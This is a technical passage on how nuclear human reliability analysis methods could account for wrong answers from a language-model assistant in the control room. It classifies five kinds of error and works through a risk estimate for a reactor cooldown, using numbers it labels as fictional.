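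To get Pc, the analyst estimates the chance of failure for each function and combines the results in the same way. For one function, the formula is

P(function fails) = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ Re

The base comes from three factors: how familiar the scenario is, how complex the task is, and how complete and reliable the information is. Each w weights one of the other 17 factors, such as training or stress. Re is a recovery factor, which is 1 if the analyst takes no credit for recovery. The weights add rather than multiply, so weights of 2 and 3 raise the base fourfold, not sixfold.

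The NRC's values for poor information are the most relevant to a wrong answer. The base probability of failure in either understanding or decisionmaking is 0.05 if a small part of the key information is missing. It rises to 0.2 if the information is largely incomplete and 0.3 if key information is misleading or inaccurate. With no adverse conditions, the lowest value for either function is 0.001, so misleading information makes failure 300 times as likely.

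These values apply to a crew that has bad information, so they belong in the part of the model where the assistant's answer is wrong. An analyst who used 0.3 whenever a crew consulted the assistant would be assuming that every answer was wrong, while one who always assumed reliable information would be leaving out the assistant's errors. The values also predate language-model assistants, so applying them to one is an extrapolation.

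### SPAR-H, ATHEANA and EPRI's decision trees

SPAR-H starts with a nominal error probability and multiplies it by a number for each performance-influencing factor. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, an analyst could add multipliers for the AI's reliability and for how well operators' trust matches that reliability. Dependence is harder to model, because SPAR-H links one human failure to the next, but with an assistant the next action depends on what the operator did before, what the AI recommended, and how the operator responded. Suppose an operator has already blamed a falling tank level on a leak, and the assistant agrees. The operator's next step depends on both the first diagnosis and the assistant's agreement, but the usual formulas don't account for the agreement.

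Analysts use ATHEANA to find error-forcing contexts, which are situations where plant conditions and human factors together make an error likely. It is the natural tool for errors of commission because the analyst starts by asking what could make a wrong action seem reasonable.

EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, has a method with eight decision trees, one for each way a crew's thinking can go wrong. An analyst answers questions about the situation and follows the branches to a probability. *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis* (Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, 2016) lists the trees, which include ones for unavailable information, misread or miscommunicated data, misleading information and a skipped step in a procedure.

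The tree for misleading information fits most wrong answers fairly well. The tree for skipped steps fits missing content less well than its name suggests, because it concerns a reader who overlooks a step on the page, while an incomplete answer leaves the step out. Place-keeping, for example, helps mainly when the step is on the page, so an analyst who used this tree without changes could give credit for protection that the crew does not have.

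### Do the methods need new structure?

In the Nuclear AI Wiki page *Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt examines SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA and concludes that the structure of all three must be extended before they can account for AI advice. The page proposes three new human failure events: following a wrong recommendation, overriding a right one, and failing to notice hallucinated information in an answer. It also proposes new performance-influencing factors, including the AI's reliability and whether its recommendation is correct.

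In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) is less convinced that AI requires new methods. Bye, who also works at IFE, does not discuss Hildebrandt's proposals. Bye accepts that digital controls and automation can create new failure modes but doubts that AI adds others, because "it is the human role towards technology that is important", not how engineers built it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so analysts could still use them for the human part of the work.

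Bye does not claim that language models are safe, and points out that developers may be satisfied with 94 percent correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around 10⁻⁶. The argument about HRA is tentative and brief, and Bye does not test it on an example.

An aviation example gives both sides some support. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Using an HRA method called Phoenix, they identified eight human failure events and explained them with seven types of crew failure. Phoenix already included six of these types, and the other, "no action taken", came from a recent proposal to extend it. Existing categories therefore covered most of the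 crew failures in a conflict between pilots and automation. But the software was not a language model and gave no advice, and Jafarli and Al-Douri still want researchers to define failure modes for AI systems and integrate them with HRA.

Some of Hildebrandt's proposed extensions are less necessary than they seem. Failing to notice a hallucination, for example, is better treated as a possible cause of an event such as "operators stop injection during feed and bleed," because it does not by itself disable any plant function. The proposed events also overlap, since an operator who bypasses an interlock because of an invented step has both followed a wrong recommendation and missed a hallucination. Similarly, a model with both a branch and a multiplier for whether the recommendation is correct could count the same wrong answer twice.

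Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* suggests modeling the assistant as a team member. In IDHEAS-ECA, work within a crew belongs to the first four functions, so an analyst can usually put an operator's exchange with an assistant under detection, understanding or decisionmaking without adding a function. The fifth function, interteam coordination, covers only work between separate teams, such as the control room crew and operators in the field. Hildebrandt considers IDHEAS-ECA the easiest of the three to extend because its fifth function covers teamwork, but "teamwork" was the fifth function in an earlier NRC framework.

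The case for changing the structure of the risk model is stronger. Even if an existing method can estimate how a crew responds to a wrong answer, the model still has to represent the answer itself, particularly when it can mislead several people. Bye is writing about the human part of the analysis, so the two positions are partly compatible. The PRA may need a new event while the method for estimating the crew's response stays much the same.

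Two groups of analysts could settle some of the remaining disagreement on paper by analysing the same scenarios in which a language model gives a wrong answer, one group using the published version of IDHEAS-ECA and the other using Hildebrandt's extensions. If the first group found a suitable place in the published version for every failure, that would support Bye's position.

Settling other parts of the disagreement would require experiments with crews. Researchers could give some crews a misleading gauge and others an equally plausible wrong answer from an AI assistant that was just as easy to check. Similar failure rates would suggest that existing values for misleading information are adequate. If crews followed the answer much more often than the gauge, the methods would need at least a new factor. If two operators who used the same assistant failed together more often than the usual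 dependence rules predict, the methods would need new structure as well. The NRC has published two similar studies, in 2014 and 2016, that tested the predictions of HRA methods against the performance of simulator crews.

### A suggested representation for each kind

No source maps all five kinds of wrong answer onto HRA, so every row of this table is an inference, though sources support parts of some rows.

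| Kind | Nearest alarm error | What exposes it before action | What exposes it after action | Likely human failure | Function affected | Suggested representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | False alarm | A search for the step or document | An unexpected plant response | Commission | Decisionmaking | A context that makes the wrong action look right |
| Missing content | Missed alarm | Comparison with the full procedure | A missing plant response, or the hazard itself | Omission, or commission if a precondition is missing | Decisionmaking or understanding | A factor for incomplete information |
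| Outdated or misapplied procedure | Alarm with an outdated threshold | The list of current documents, or the entry conditions | A plant response that does not fit, often late | Either | Decisionmaking or understanding | A separate event that several human failures can share |
| Wrong number | None; closest to a miscalibrated gauge | The value in the source | A parameter that drifts out of range | Commission for a wrong target, omission for a wrong cue | Decisionmaking or detection | A separate event, with its effect on timing |
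| Misread question | None | An answer that states its subject | A response that does not fit the crew's intention | Either | Detection | Factors that affect how the operator asks and reads |

The most worrying fabrications invent permission for an action, as step 14b does for bypassing the interlock, and so lead to errors of commission. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes a Korean scheme for classifying simulator errors that has a category for unguided or unauthorized manipulation, such as closing a valve when no procedure calls for it. Here, however, the crew believes a procedure does call for the action. The analyst therefore needs to search for contexts by asking which invented permissions a crew would believe. Nuclear AI Wiki gives some support for the choice of function, since it treats following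 a wrong recommendation without independent evaluation as a failure of decisionmaking.

Missing content often leads to a failure that the analysis already includes, so a factor is usually enough to represent it. If an answer about feed and bleed leaves out the relief valves, the result is the familiar event "operators fail to initiate feed and bleed cooling", and only its probability changes. A crew with an incomplete answer starts with the wrong plan, so in IDHEAS-ECA the failure is in decisionmaking, or in understanding if the answer left out a warning or a diagnosis. It is not in action execution, which covers crews that have the right plan but carry it out badly. The NRC's value of 0.05 for slightly incomplete information could be too low, because the crew may not know that anything is missing.

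A factor alone is not enough to represent an answer that omits a precondition. If the crew cools the vessel without checking V-12, it may commit an error that the reliability analysis does not include. The analyst should add a human failure event for that error, provided that the action could disable a function the scenario requires.

An outdated or misapplied procedure can lead to either type of human error. The old cooldown limit allows the crew to cool too fast, which is an error of commission, while an old cue for feed and bleed could make the crew start too late, which is an error of omission. IDHEAS-ECA has a weight of 17 for understanding and decisionmaking when a procedure does not match the situation. But the NRC describes a procedure that the crew has to adapt, so that crew may know about the mismatch, while a crew reading revision 4 may not. The main reason to use a separate event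 is that one old file can mislead every crew that asks the language model, and a factor applied separately to each human failure would hide this common cause.

A wrong number can affect both Pc and Pt in IDHEAS-ECA. If the assistant gives the level for starting feed and bleed as 17 percent instead of 27, the crew sees the correct reading but does not recognize it as the cue, which is a failure of detection. The time available runs from when operators acknowledge the cue until the action would no longer help. Waiting for the lower level uses up part of that time, so the error raises Pt even if the crew then does everything correctly. A multiplier on Pc would not account for this lost time.

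If the assistant instead gives a cooldown limit of 60 °C per hour, the crew adopts the wrong target and makes an error of commission. Park and colleagues describe a scheme that records "wrong quantity" as a separate type of error for tasks such as adjusting a valve or cooling down a reactor. Simulator data on such errors could eventually help analysts, although turning a control too far on one's own differs from correctly carrying out bad advice. Modeling the wrong quantity as a separate event also lets the analyst distinguish small errors from large ones, which crews are more likely to notice.

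The misread question fits the existing methods least well. Detection in IDHEAS-ECA includes acquiring information by reading and communicating, so it can reasonably cover an operator mistaking the heat-up limit for the cooldown limit. EPRI's tree for misread or miscommunicated data is similar. Modeling the misread question as a separate event with a fixed probability would hide the operator's part in the error. Hurry can affect both how the operator words the question and how carefully they read the answer. Factors can represent this connection, and IDHEAS-ECA already doubles the chance of a detection failure under time pressure. The NRC's information factor is the obvious one to add, but it has no values for detection. This gap is better evidence for Hildebrandt's position than fabrications are, since they resemble other misleading information.

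### When a second check is not independent

A second person helps most when they have different information from the first. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes three ways in which one human failure can make another more likely. The first failure may change the situation, both actions may need the same limited resources, or both may rely on the same cognitive information, such as a procedure or a mental model of what is happening. Two people who consult the same assistant have the third problem, because both may base their understanding of the plant on the same answer.

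This extends the guidance, which covers pairs of human failure events and does not mention assistants. A colleague who fails to catch an error has not necessarily caused a second human failure event. But the NRC notes that evaluating recovery is much like analysing dependence, so the same reasoning should apply.

How much the second check depends on the first varies with the kind of error. If a supervisor asks the assistant to confirm the cooldown limit and its document search still returns revision 4, the supervisor will get the old limit too. Kichline and colleagues call it complete dependence when one failure always leads to another, and they set the probability of the second failure to 1. An invented step may change or disappear when someone asks again, so the second check has some value. If the assistant misread the operator's question, a supervisor who rewords it may get the right answer,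 but one who copies it probably won't.

A second assistant helps only if it does not share the source of the error. Two different models that search the same files can both return revision 4. Hildebrandt's wiki lists a related problem, "monoculture collapse", in which several AI systems fail together because they share a model.

Ignoring a shared source can make the risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong, and two operators each have a 50 percent chance of acting on a wrong answer. Each operator then has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of failing. An analyst who treated their failures as independent would multiply 0.005 by 0.005 and expect both to fail once in 40,000 occasions. But if both receive the same answer, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is 100 times as high. The chance would be higher still if the operators influenced each other.

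### What credit for recovery requires

In IDHEAS-ECA, a recovery factor of 2 halves the estimated chance of a failure. The NRC gives no standard values because the potential for recovery depends on the situation. In the NRC's sample worksheet for feed and bleed, the analyst used judgement to assign detection a factor of 2, which made little difference to the result. Without standard values, an analyst can defend a factor only by naming what would reveal the error, who would notice it, and how much time they would have.

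Poorly specified recovery credit can badly distort an estimate. Presley and colleagues report that analysts interpreted EPRI's original recovery guidance so differently that estimates for similar actions at different plants could vary by orders of magnitude. The method's recovery values, given below as the chance that recovery fails, differ by person and by type of failure.

| Who might catch the error | Misleading information | Skipped step (most branches) | Misread or miscommunicated data |
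|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | No credit | Depends on time | No credit |
| Extra crew member | 0.5 | 0.5 | No credit |
| Shift technical advisor | Depends on time | No credit | Depends on time |
| Emergency response facility | 0.1 | Depends on time | Depends on time |

The table gives no credit for the same person recovering from misleading information, presumably because someone who believes it has little reason to look again. Where EPRI allows credit for self-review, Presley and colleagues require a second cue, such as an alarm or a later procedure step that sends the reader back to the earlier decision. A crew that works from an assistant's answer instead of the procedure may never reach that later step. But the table may be too strict for cases where the assistant misreads the question. If the answer begins "The heat-up limit is", an operator who asked about something else has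 a cue that a misread gauge does not provide.

The analyst has to name a person because people in different roles watch for different things. The shift technical advisor, who oversees the control room's response, monitors key plant readings but does not follow the procedure step by step. The same is true of staff in the emergency response facility, which is usually ready about an hour after activation. Presley and colleagues explain that these staff would not know if the crew had skipped a step, but would notice the water level falling in a steam generator. The advisor and the facility staff would probably not notice that an answer had left out the V-12 check until the pressure changed.

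People need time to notice the cue, work out what it means and repeat the action correctly. When less than 15 minutes are available, EPRI's software treats recovery as highly dependent on the original error and assumes that recovery fails at least half the time. The minimum chance of failure falls to one in seven for 15 to 30 minutes and one in 20 for 30 to 60 minutes. When more than an hour is available, the software treats recovery as independent of the original error.

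The feed-and-bleed crew has 7 to 14 minutes to spare, so recovery would be highly dependent even if the second cue came immediately. If the second cue came five minutes after the first and the crew had to repeat the whole response, it would have 2 to 9 minutes to spare. If the cue came after 12 minutes, the crew would have at most two minutes to spare and might be five minutes short. In that case, the analyst should give little or no credit for recovery, however obvious the cue was.

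A later check is not independent if it relies on the same source as the first. EPRI's timing rule would treat a colleague who checked the cooldown limit 90 minutes later as independent, but if that colleague asked the same assistant, revision 4 could still be in its files. In such cases, an analyst should ignore the timing rule and give no credit for the second check unless the colleague uses different evidence.

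The NRC also warns against counting recovery twice, because its base probabilities and weights already account for people checking their own and each other's work. A language model may weaken those checks if operators come to trust it. IDHEAS-ECA has a weight of 10 for detection and action execution when peer checking is absent or ineffective, so an analyst could have reason to raise the estimated error probability for operators using an assistant before considering any credit for recovery.

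## What does the classification change in a worked estimate?

The cooldown example can show how much an estimate depends on separating the five kinds of wrong answer. The plant and the inputs below are fictional and only illustrate the method. The inputs loosely follow the evidence in making missing content the most common kind and the hardest to notice.

### The estimate

Suppose that an operator asks the assistant one question before cooling the vessel. For each kind of wrong answer, q is the chance that the answer has that fault, m is the chance that the crew does not catch it before acting, and u is the chance that the crew, having acted on it, does not correct the error in time. The estimate is

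P = the sum, over the five kinds, of q × m × u

This is the part of the earlier weighted sum that covers wrong answers, with the crew's chance of failure split into m and u. The split is useful because m depends mostly on the answer and the documents, while u depends on how the plant responds and the time left.

| Kind | q | m | u | q × m × u | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.8% |
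| Missing content | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0035 | 67.2% |
| Outdated or misapplied procedure | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.00072 | 13.8% |
| Wrong number | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.00045 | 8.6% |
| Misread question | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 9.6% |
| Total | 0.024 | | | 0.00521 | 100% |

Out of 100,000 such questions, 2,400 would get a faulty answer. Crews would catch 1,020 of the faults before acting and correct another 859 afterwards, leaving 521 uncorrected errors, or about one per 190 questions. Missing content accounts for 42 percent of the faulty answers but two-thirds of the uncorrected errors, because crews miss it at both stages more often than they miss any other kind of fault.

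### What a single "hallucination" category does

An analyst who knew only that 2.4 percent of answers were "hallucinations" would have to use one value of m and one of u for all of them. Most people take the word to mean invented facts, so the analyst might well choose the values for fabrication. The estimate would then be about eleven times too low, at 0.024 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00048, or about one error per 2,100 questions.

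An analyst who uses a single category can still get the right total by averaging m × u across the kinds of fault, weighted by how common each kind is. That average is 0.217, and 0.024 × 0.217 gives 0.0052. But the analyst would need the separate values to calculate the average, and it would be wrong as soon as the mix of faults changed. If an update to the assistant stopped all fabrications, for example, faulty answers would fall by 8 percent. An analyst who kept the old average would expect errors to fall by 8 percent too, but they would fall by less than 1 percent.

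### Comparing remedies

The estimate can also show which safeguard would help most. The table is based on the assumption that each safeguard cuts m to a tenth of its value for the kinds of wrong answer it is meant to catch and leaves m unchanged for the others.

| Remedy | Kinds it catches | New total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | Fabrication and wrong number | 0.00477 | 8% |
| Restating the question | Misread question | 0.00476 | 9% |
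| Checking the list of current documents | Outdated or misapplied procedure | 0.00456 | 12% |
| Comparing the answer with the procedure's list of steps | Missing content | 0.00206 | 60% |

The source check is the least effective of the four in this estimate. With a single hallucination category, it would look like the obvious choice, because it is the natural remedy for invented facts.

The remedies overlap more in practice than in the table. An operator who opens revision 5 to check the limit and reads all of step 14 will also see the valve check. If the source check worked that way every time, it would remove about 69 percent of the total instead of 8 percent. A plant might therefore gain more from requiring operators to read the whole step than from improving citations, although reading whole steps takes time and gives operators less reason to ask the assistant.

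A tenfold cut may also be harder to achieve for missing content than for the other kinds. Fox and colleagues tested two list-based methods on clinical notes, and the better one found only 37 percent of the incomplete notes. If software caught 37 percent of the gaps that crews would otherwise miss, it would remove about 25 percent of the total, which is still more than any of the other three remedies would remove with a full tenfold cut. The list of current documents would be the better choice only if the software caught fewer than about one gap in five.

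### When the ranking changes

The next table changes some of the other assumptions, again supposing that every remedy cuts m tenfold.

| Assumption | Total | Share from missing content | Most effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.0052 | 67% | List of steps |
| m is 0.65 for every kind | 0.0054 | 60% | List of steps |
| m is 0.65 and u is 0.3 for every kind | 0.0047 | 42% | List of steps |
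| Missing content is a fifth as common | 0.0024 | 29% | List of current documents, narrowly |
| One answer in ten uses an outdated procedure | 0.0225 | 16% | List of current documents |
| A missing valve check matters on one cooldown in 20 | 0.0019 | 9% | List of current documents |

No experiment has shown whether people catch some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. In the second row, people are assumed to miss all five kinds equally often. The total hardly changes, and missing content still causes the largest share of errors. In the third row, all five kinds also have the same chance of later correction, so each kind's share of the errors equals its share of the faulty answers. A single category would then be enough to estimate the total, but not to choose a remedy.

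The fifth row could describe a plant whose document search still contains some old revisions. Outdated procedures contribute more to the estimate than missing content once they affect about one answer in 50. That rate could jump overnight, unlike most of the inputs, for example when a plant issues a new revision and nobody updates the search index.

The last row changes what counts as a failure. The original estimate treats every uncorrected error as equally serious, but cooling without checking V-12 does no harm if the valve is open. If it is closed on one cooldown in 20, the contribution from missing content falls from 0.0035 to 0.000175, and only fabrication contributes less. Missing content remains the largest contributor only if the valve is closed on more than about one cooldown in five, a rate that would indicate a badly run plant.

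A full risk model would include the valve's position as a separate event. The other kinds of error need similar treatment, since cooling at 60 °C per hour may be within the vessel's margin, and permission to bypass an interlock matters only if the interlock has blocked the pump. An analyst should multiply each term by the chance that the error makes the plant lose a function. Without that factor, the estimate is a count of uncorrected errors and not yet a human error probability.

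Several modest mistakes together could also change the ranking. If q, m and u for missing content were each 1.7 times too high, the true values would be about 0.006, 0.41 and 0.29, and missing content would rank just below outdated procedures. Few analysts could claim to know any of the three to better than a factor of 1.7.

### What the formula leaves out

One answer can have several faults. If the faults are unrelated, this barely changes the sum, because two rare faults seldom occur together. But one fault can affect whether the crew notices another. An operator who looks up an invented step 14b may find the missing valve check while doing so, but correcting an old limit from memory will not reveal it.

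The value of q depends on the questions as well as the assistant, and harder or vaguer questions could raise it for several kinds of wrong answer at once. The chance of an uncorrected error also grows with the number of questions. If a crew asked five separate questions during a cooldown, each with the same risks, the chance of at least one uncorrected error would be about 2.6 percent.

Crews that are more likely to miss a fault may also be more likely to fail to correct it. Suppose that half of all crews are hurried, overlook 90 percent of gaps and fail to correct 80 percent of the resulting errors, while the other half overlook 50 percent and fail to correct 20 percent. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.5, but the chance that a gap gets past both stages is 0.41, rather than the 0.35 obtained by multiplying them. This effect is limited because a fault cannot get past both stages more often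 than it gets past the one that is harder to get past. With the averages in the first table, a link between m and u could raise the total by at most about 60 percent, to 0.0083. Measuring u only among crews that have already missed the fault would avoid the problem.

The estimate's largest omission is that it doesn't count the crew mistakes an assistant may catch. For example, the testbed assistant that Lim and colleagues built flagged inconsistent sensor readings. A fair estimate has to compare the crew's errors with and without the assistant.

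Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that a crew without an assistant gets the cooldown wrong once in 100 times, and that a right answer from the assistant reduces this rate to 0.003. With the assistant, the chance of an error is 0.976 × 0.003 for the right answers plus 0.00521 for the wrong ones, or about 0.0081. The assistant therefore prevents about a fifth of the errors. An analyst who used the single hallucination category would get 0.0034 and conclude that it prevented two-thirds. Adding the comparison with the list of steps to the assistant would lower the error rate from 0.0081 to 0.0050, half the rate without an assistant. Without that comparison, if right answers reduced the crew's error rate only to 0.005, the assistant would cause slightly more errors than it prevented.

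### Data for correcting errors after action

The best existing data concern u. Two sets of simulator results show how often trained crews fail to correct their own errors. The first, from Park and colleagues, covers Korean crews in older analog control rooms and in digital ones. The digital data come from 165 training records from 2017 to 2019. The second comes from a Halden Reactor Project study in which five US crews went through three difficult emergencies. Xing and colleagues cite this study in the draft of IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data.

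| Type of error | Not corrected, Korean analog | Not corrected, Korean digital | Not corrected, US crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 11 of 17 | 12 of 27 | 3 of 5 |
| Interpreting the situation | 6 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 |
| Planning or deciding | 60 of 83 | 106 of 146 | 21 of 25 |
| Carrying out the action | 11 of 20 | 67 of 77 | 13 of 18 |

The studies' categories do not match perfectly, and the US breakdown adds up to 12 corrected errors, although the draft gives the total as 13. Even so, crews failed to correct most errors of nearly every type. These failure rates are well above the 0.1 to 0.5 in the cooldown example.

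An analyst could try replacing u with the digital figures. A misread question is mainly a failure to get the right information, so it would take 0.44, the value for gathering information. The other four kinds lead the crew to plan the wrong action, so they would take 0.73. The total would rise from 0.0052 to 0.0093, and missing content would make up 55 percent of it. The ranking of the remedies would barely change, since comparing the answer with the list of steps would still remove about half of the total.

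The true u could be higher still, because these were the crews' own errors, made with a correct procedure at hand, whereas a crew that has followed a wrong answer may believe it did everything right. But some of the uncorrected errors may have been too minor for anyone to bother with. An ordinary cooldown takes hours, which leaves more time for correction than an emergency does.

In at least one experiment, the kind of error affected how often people corrected it. Xing and colleagues cite a Korean study in which 48 people operated on-screen controls. Participants corrected 93 percent of the errors in which they opened the wrong screen, but only 5 percent of those in which they forgot to select an operation. All of these were errors in carrying out an action, so a single recovery rate for that category would have hidden most of the difference. The contrast resembles the one between an invented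 valve and a missing valve check, although the participants were operating controls rather than evaluating advice.

Park and colleagues also studied people working alone on simplified simulators. Licensed operators corrected 12 of their 52 errors on the simpler simulator and 3 of 27 on the more complex one, while students corrected 6 of 68 and none of 82. Some people noticed their error within seconds. Others corrected it only when a later step repeated the task or dealt with an affected system, as happened with all three corrections on the complex simulator. A second V-12 check later in the cooldown procedure could therefore reduce u, if the crew was following the procedure and not just the assistant's answer.

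Counts like these depend on what qualifies as a correction. The IDHEAS-DATA draft describes 17 maintenance errors and gives their recovery rate as 12 out of 17 in one place and 9 out of 17 in another. Scheduled tests revealed nine of the errors, people found three by chance, and five were discovered only when the equipment had to work. The higher figure apparently includes the three chance discoveries, which an analyst should not rely on.

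The estimate also needs timing data, because a correction that comes too late does not count. Chang (2024) reports in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that the error factor for the time crews need can reach six for control-room actions. The uncertainty is greatest for short actions, while a factor of two seems a reasonable bound for long ones. For example, a crew might notice the problem with 15 minutes left, when a typical crew needs five. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, as Chang reports they generally do, about 16 percent of crews would run out of time with an error factor of six, compared with about 0.5 percent with a factor of two.

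None of this provides a ready-made table of u values. Xing and colleagues call the modeling of recovery "underdeveloped", and Heo, Ahn and colleagues, in *Characterization of Recovery Human Action Mechanisms in Nuclear Power Plants*, say that existing methods do not specifically consider recovery as it happens in real plants. Chang says the IDHEAS-ECA guidance does not make clear whether its values already include the chances to recover that arise as an accident unfolds, so combining them with a u from simulator data could count some recovery twice. The NRC has since published the final version of its data collection, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), and a companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025). Analysts should check any value from the draft against them.

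### Data for the other two inputs

The simulator studies provide less evidence about m, because no assistant was giving the crews wrong answers. The nearest substitute is the NRC's SACADA database, which records how crews perform in simulator training and what cues they had. In one scenario described by Chang, one of 14 crews failed to notice that a cooling-water pump had stopped. The crews had to notice the alarm without a procedure prompting them to look, and Chang reports that most failures to detect a signal in SACADA happen in this situation. This gives some support to a high m for missing content, since a crew working from an incomplete answer also has no prompt to look for the gap. Estimating actual values of m would require an experiment with planted errors.

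A plant could measure q without operators by putting realistic questions to its own assistant and having experts classify the faults in its answers. The Korean database divides control-room work into 22 types of task, such as reading a value, comparing parameters or moving to another procedure. These types could help testers choose a representative set of questions. The reactor licensing examination that Hwang and colleagues used would be less suitable, because testers cannot detect missing content from multiple-choice answers.

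Rare faults take many questions to measure. Testers would need about 1,500 answers with no fabrications to be 95 percent confident that fabrications affect fewer than one answer in 500. If missing content affected one answer in 100, the same test would find about 15 cases, enough to estimate that q is between roughly 0.006 and 0.016. The plant would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the model or the document index changed.

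With a limited budget, it makes sense to start with the inputs that affect the total most. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, show how to find them. They built a simplified model with a structure like that of IDHEAS-ECA, fitted it to 21 rows of synthetic data, and calculated which inputs contributed most to the uncertainty in the result. The 95th percentile of the estimated error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th in their three cases, and they suggest it could be 5 to 10 times the 5th where data are sparse. Conditions with fewer than three data entries caused most of the uncertainty.

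In the cooldown example, a 10 percent error in any of the three inputs for missing content changes the total by nearly 7 percent, while the same error in an input for fabrication changes it by less than 0.1 percent. Testers should therefore measure missing content first, and find out how often V-12 is closed, which the plant's records may already show.
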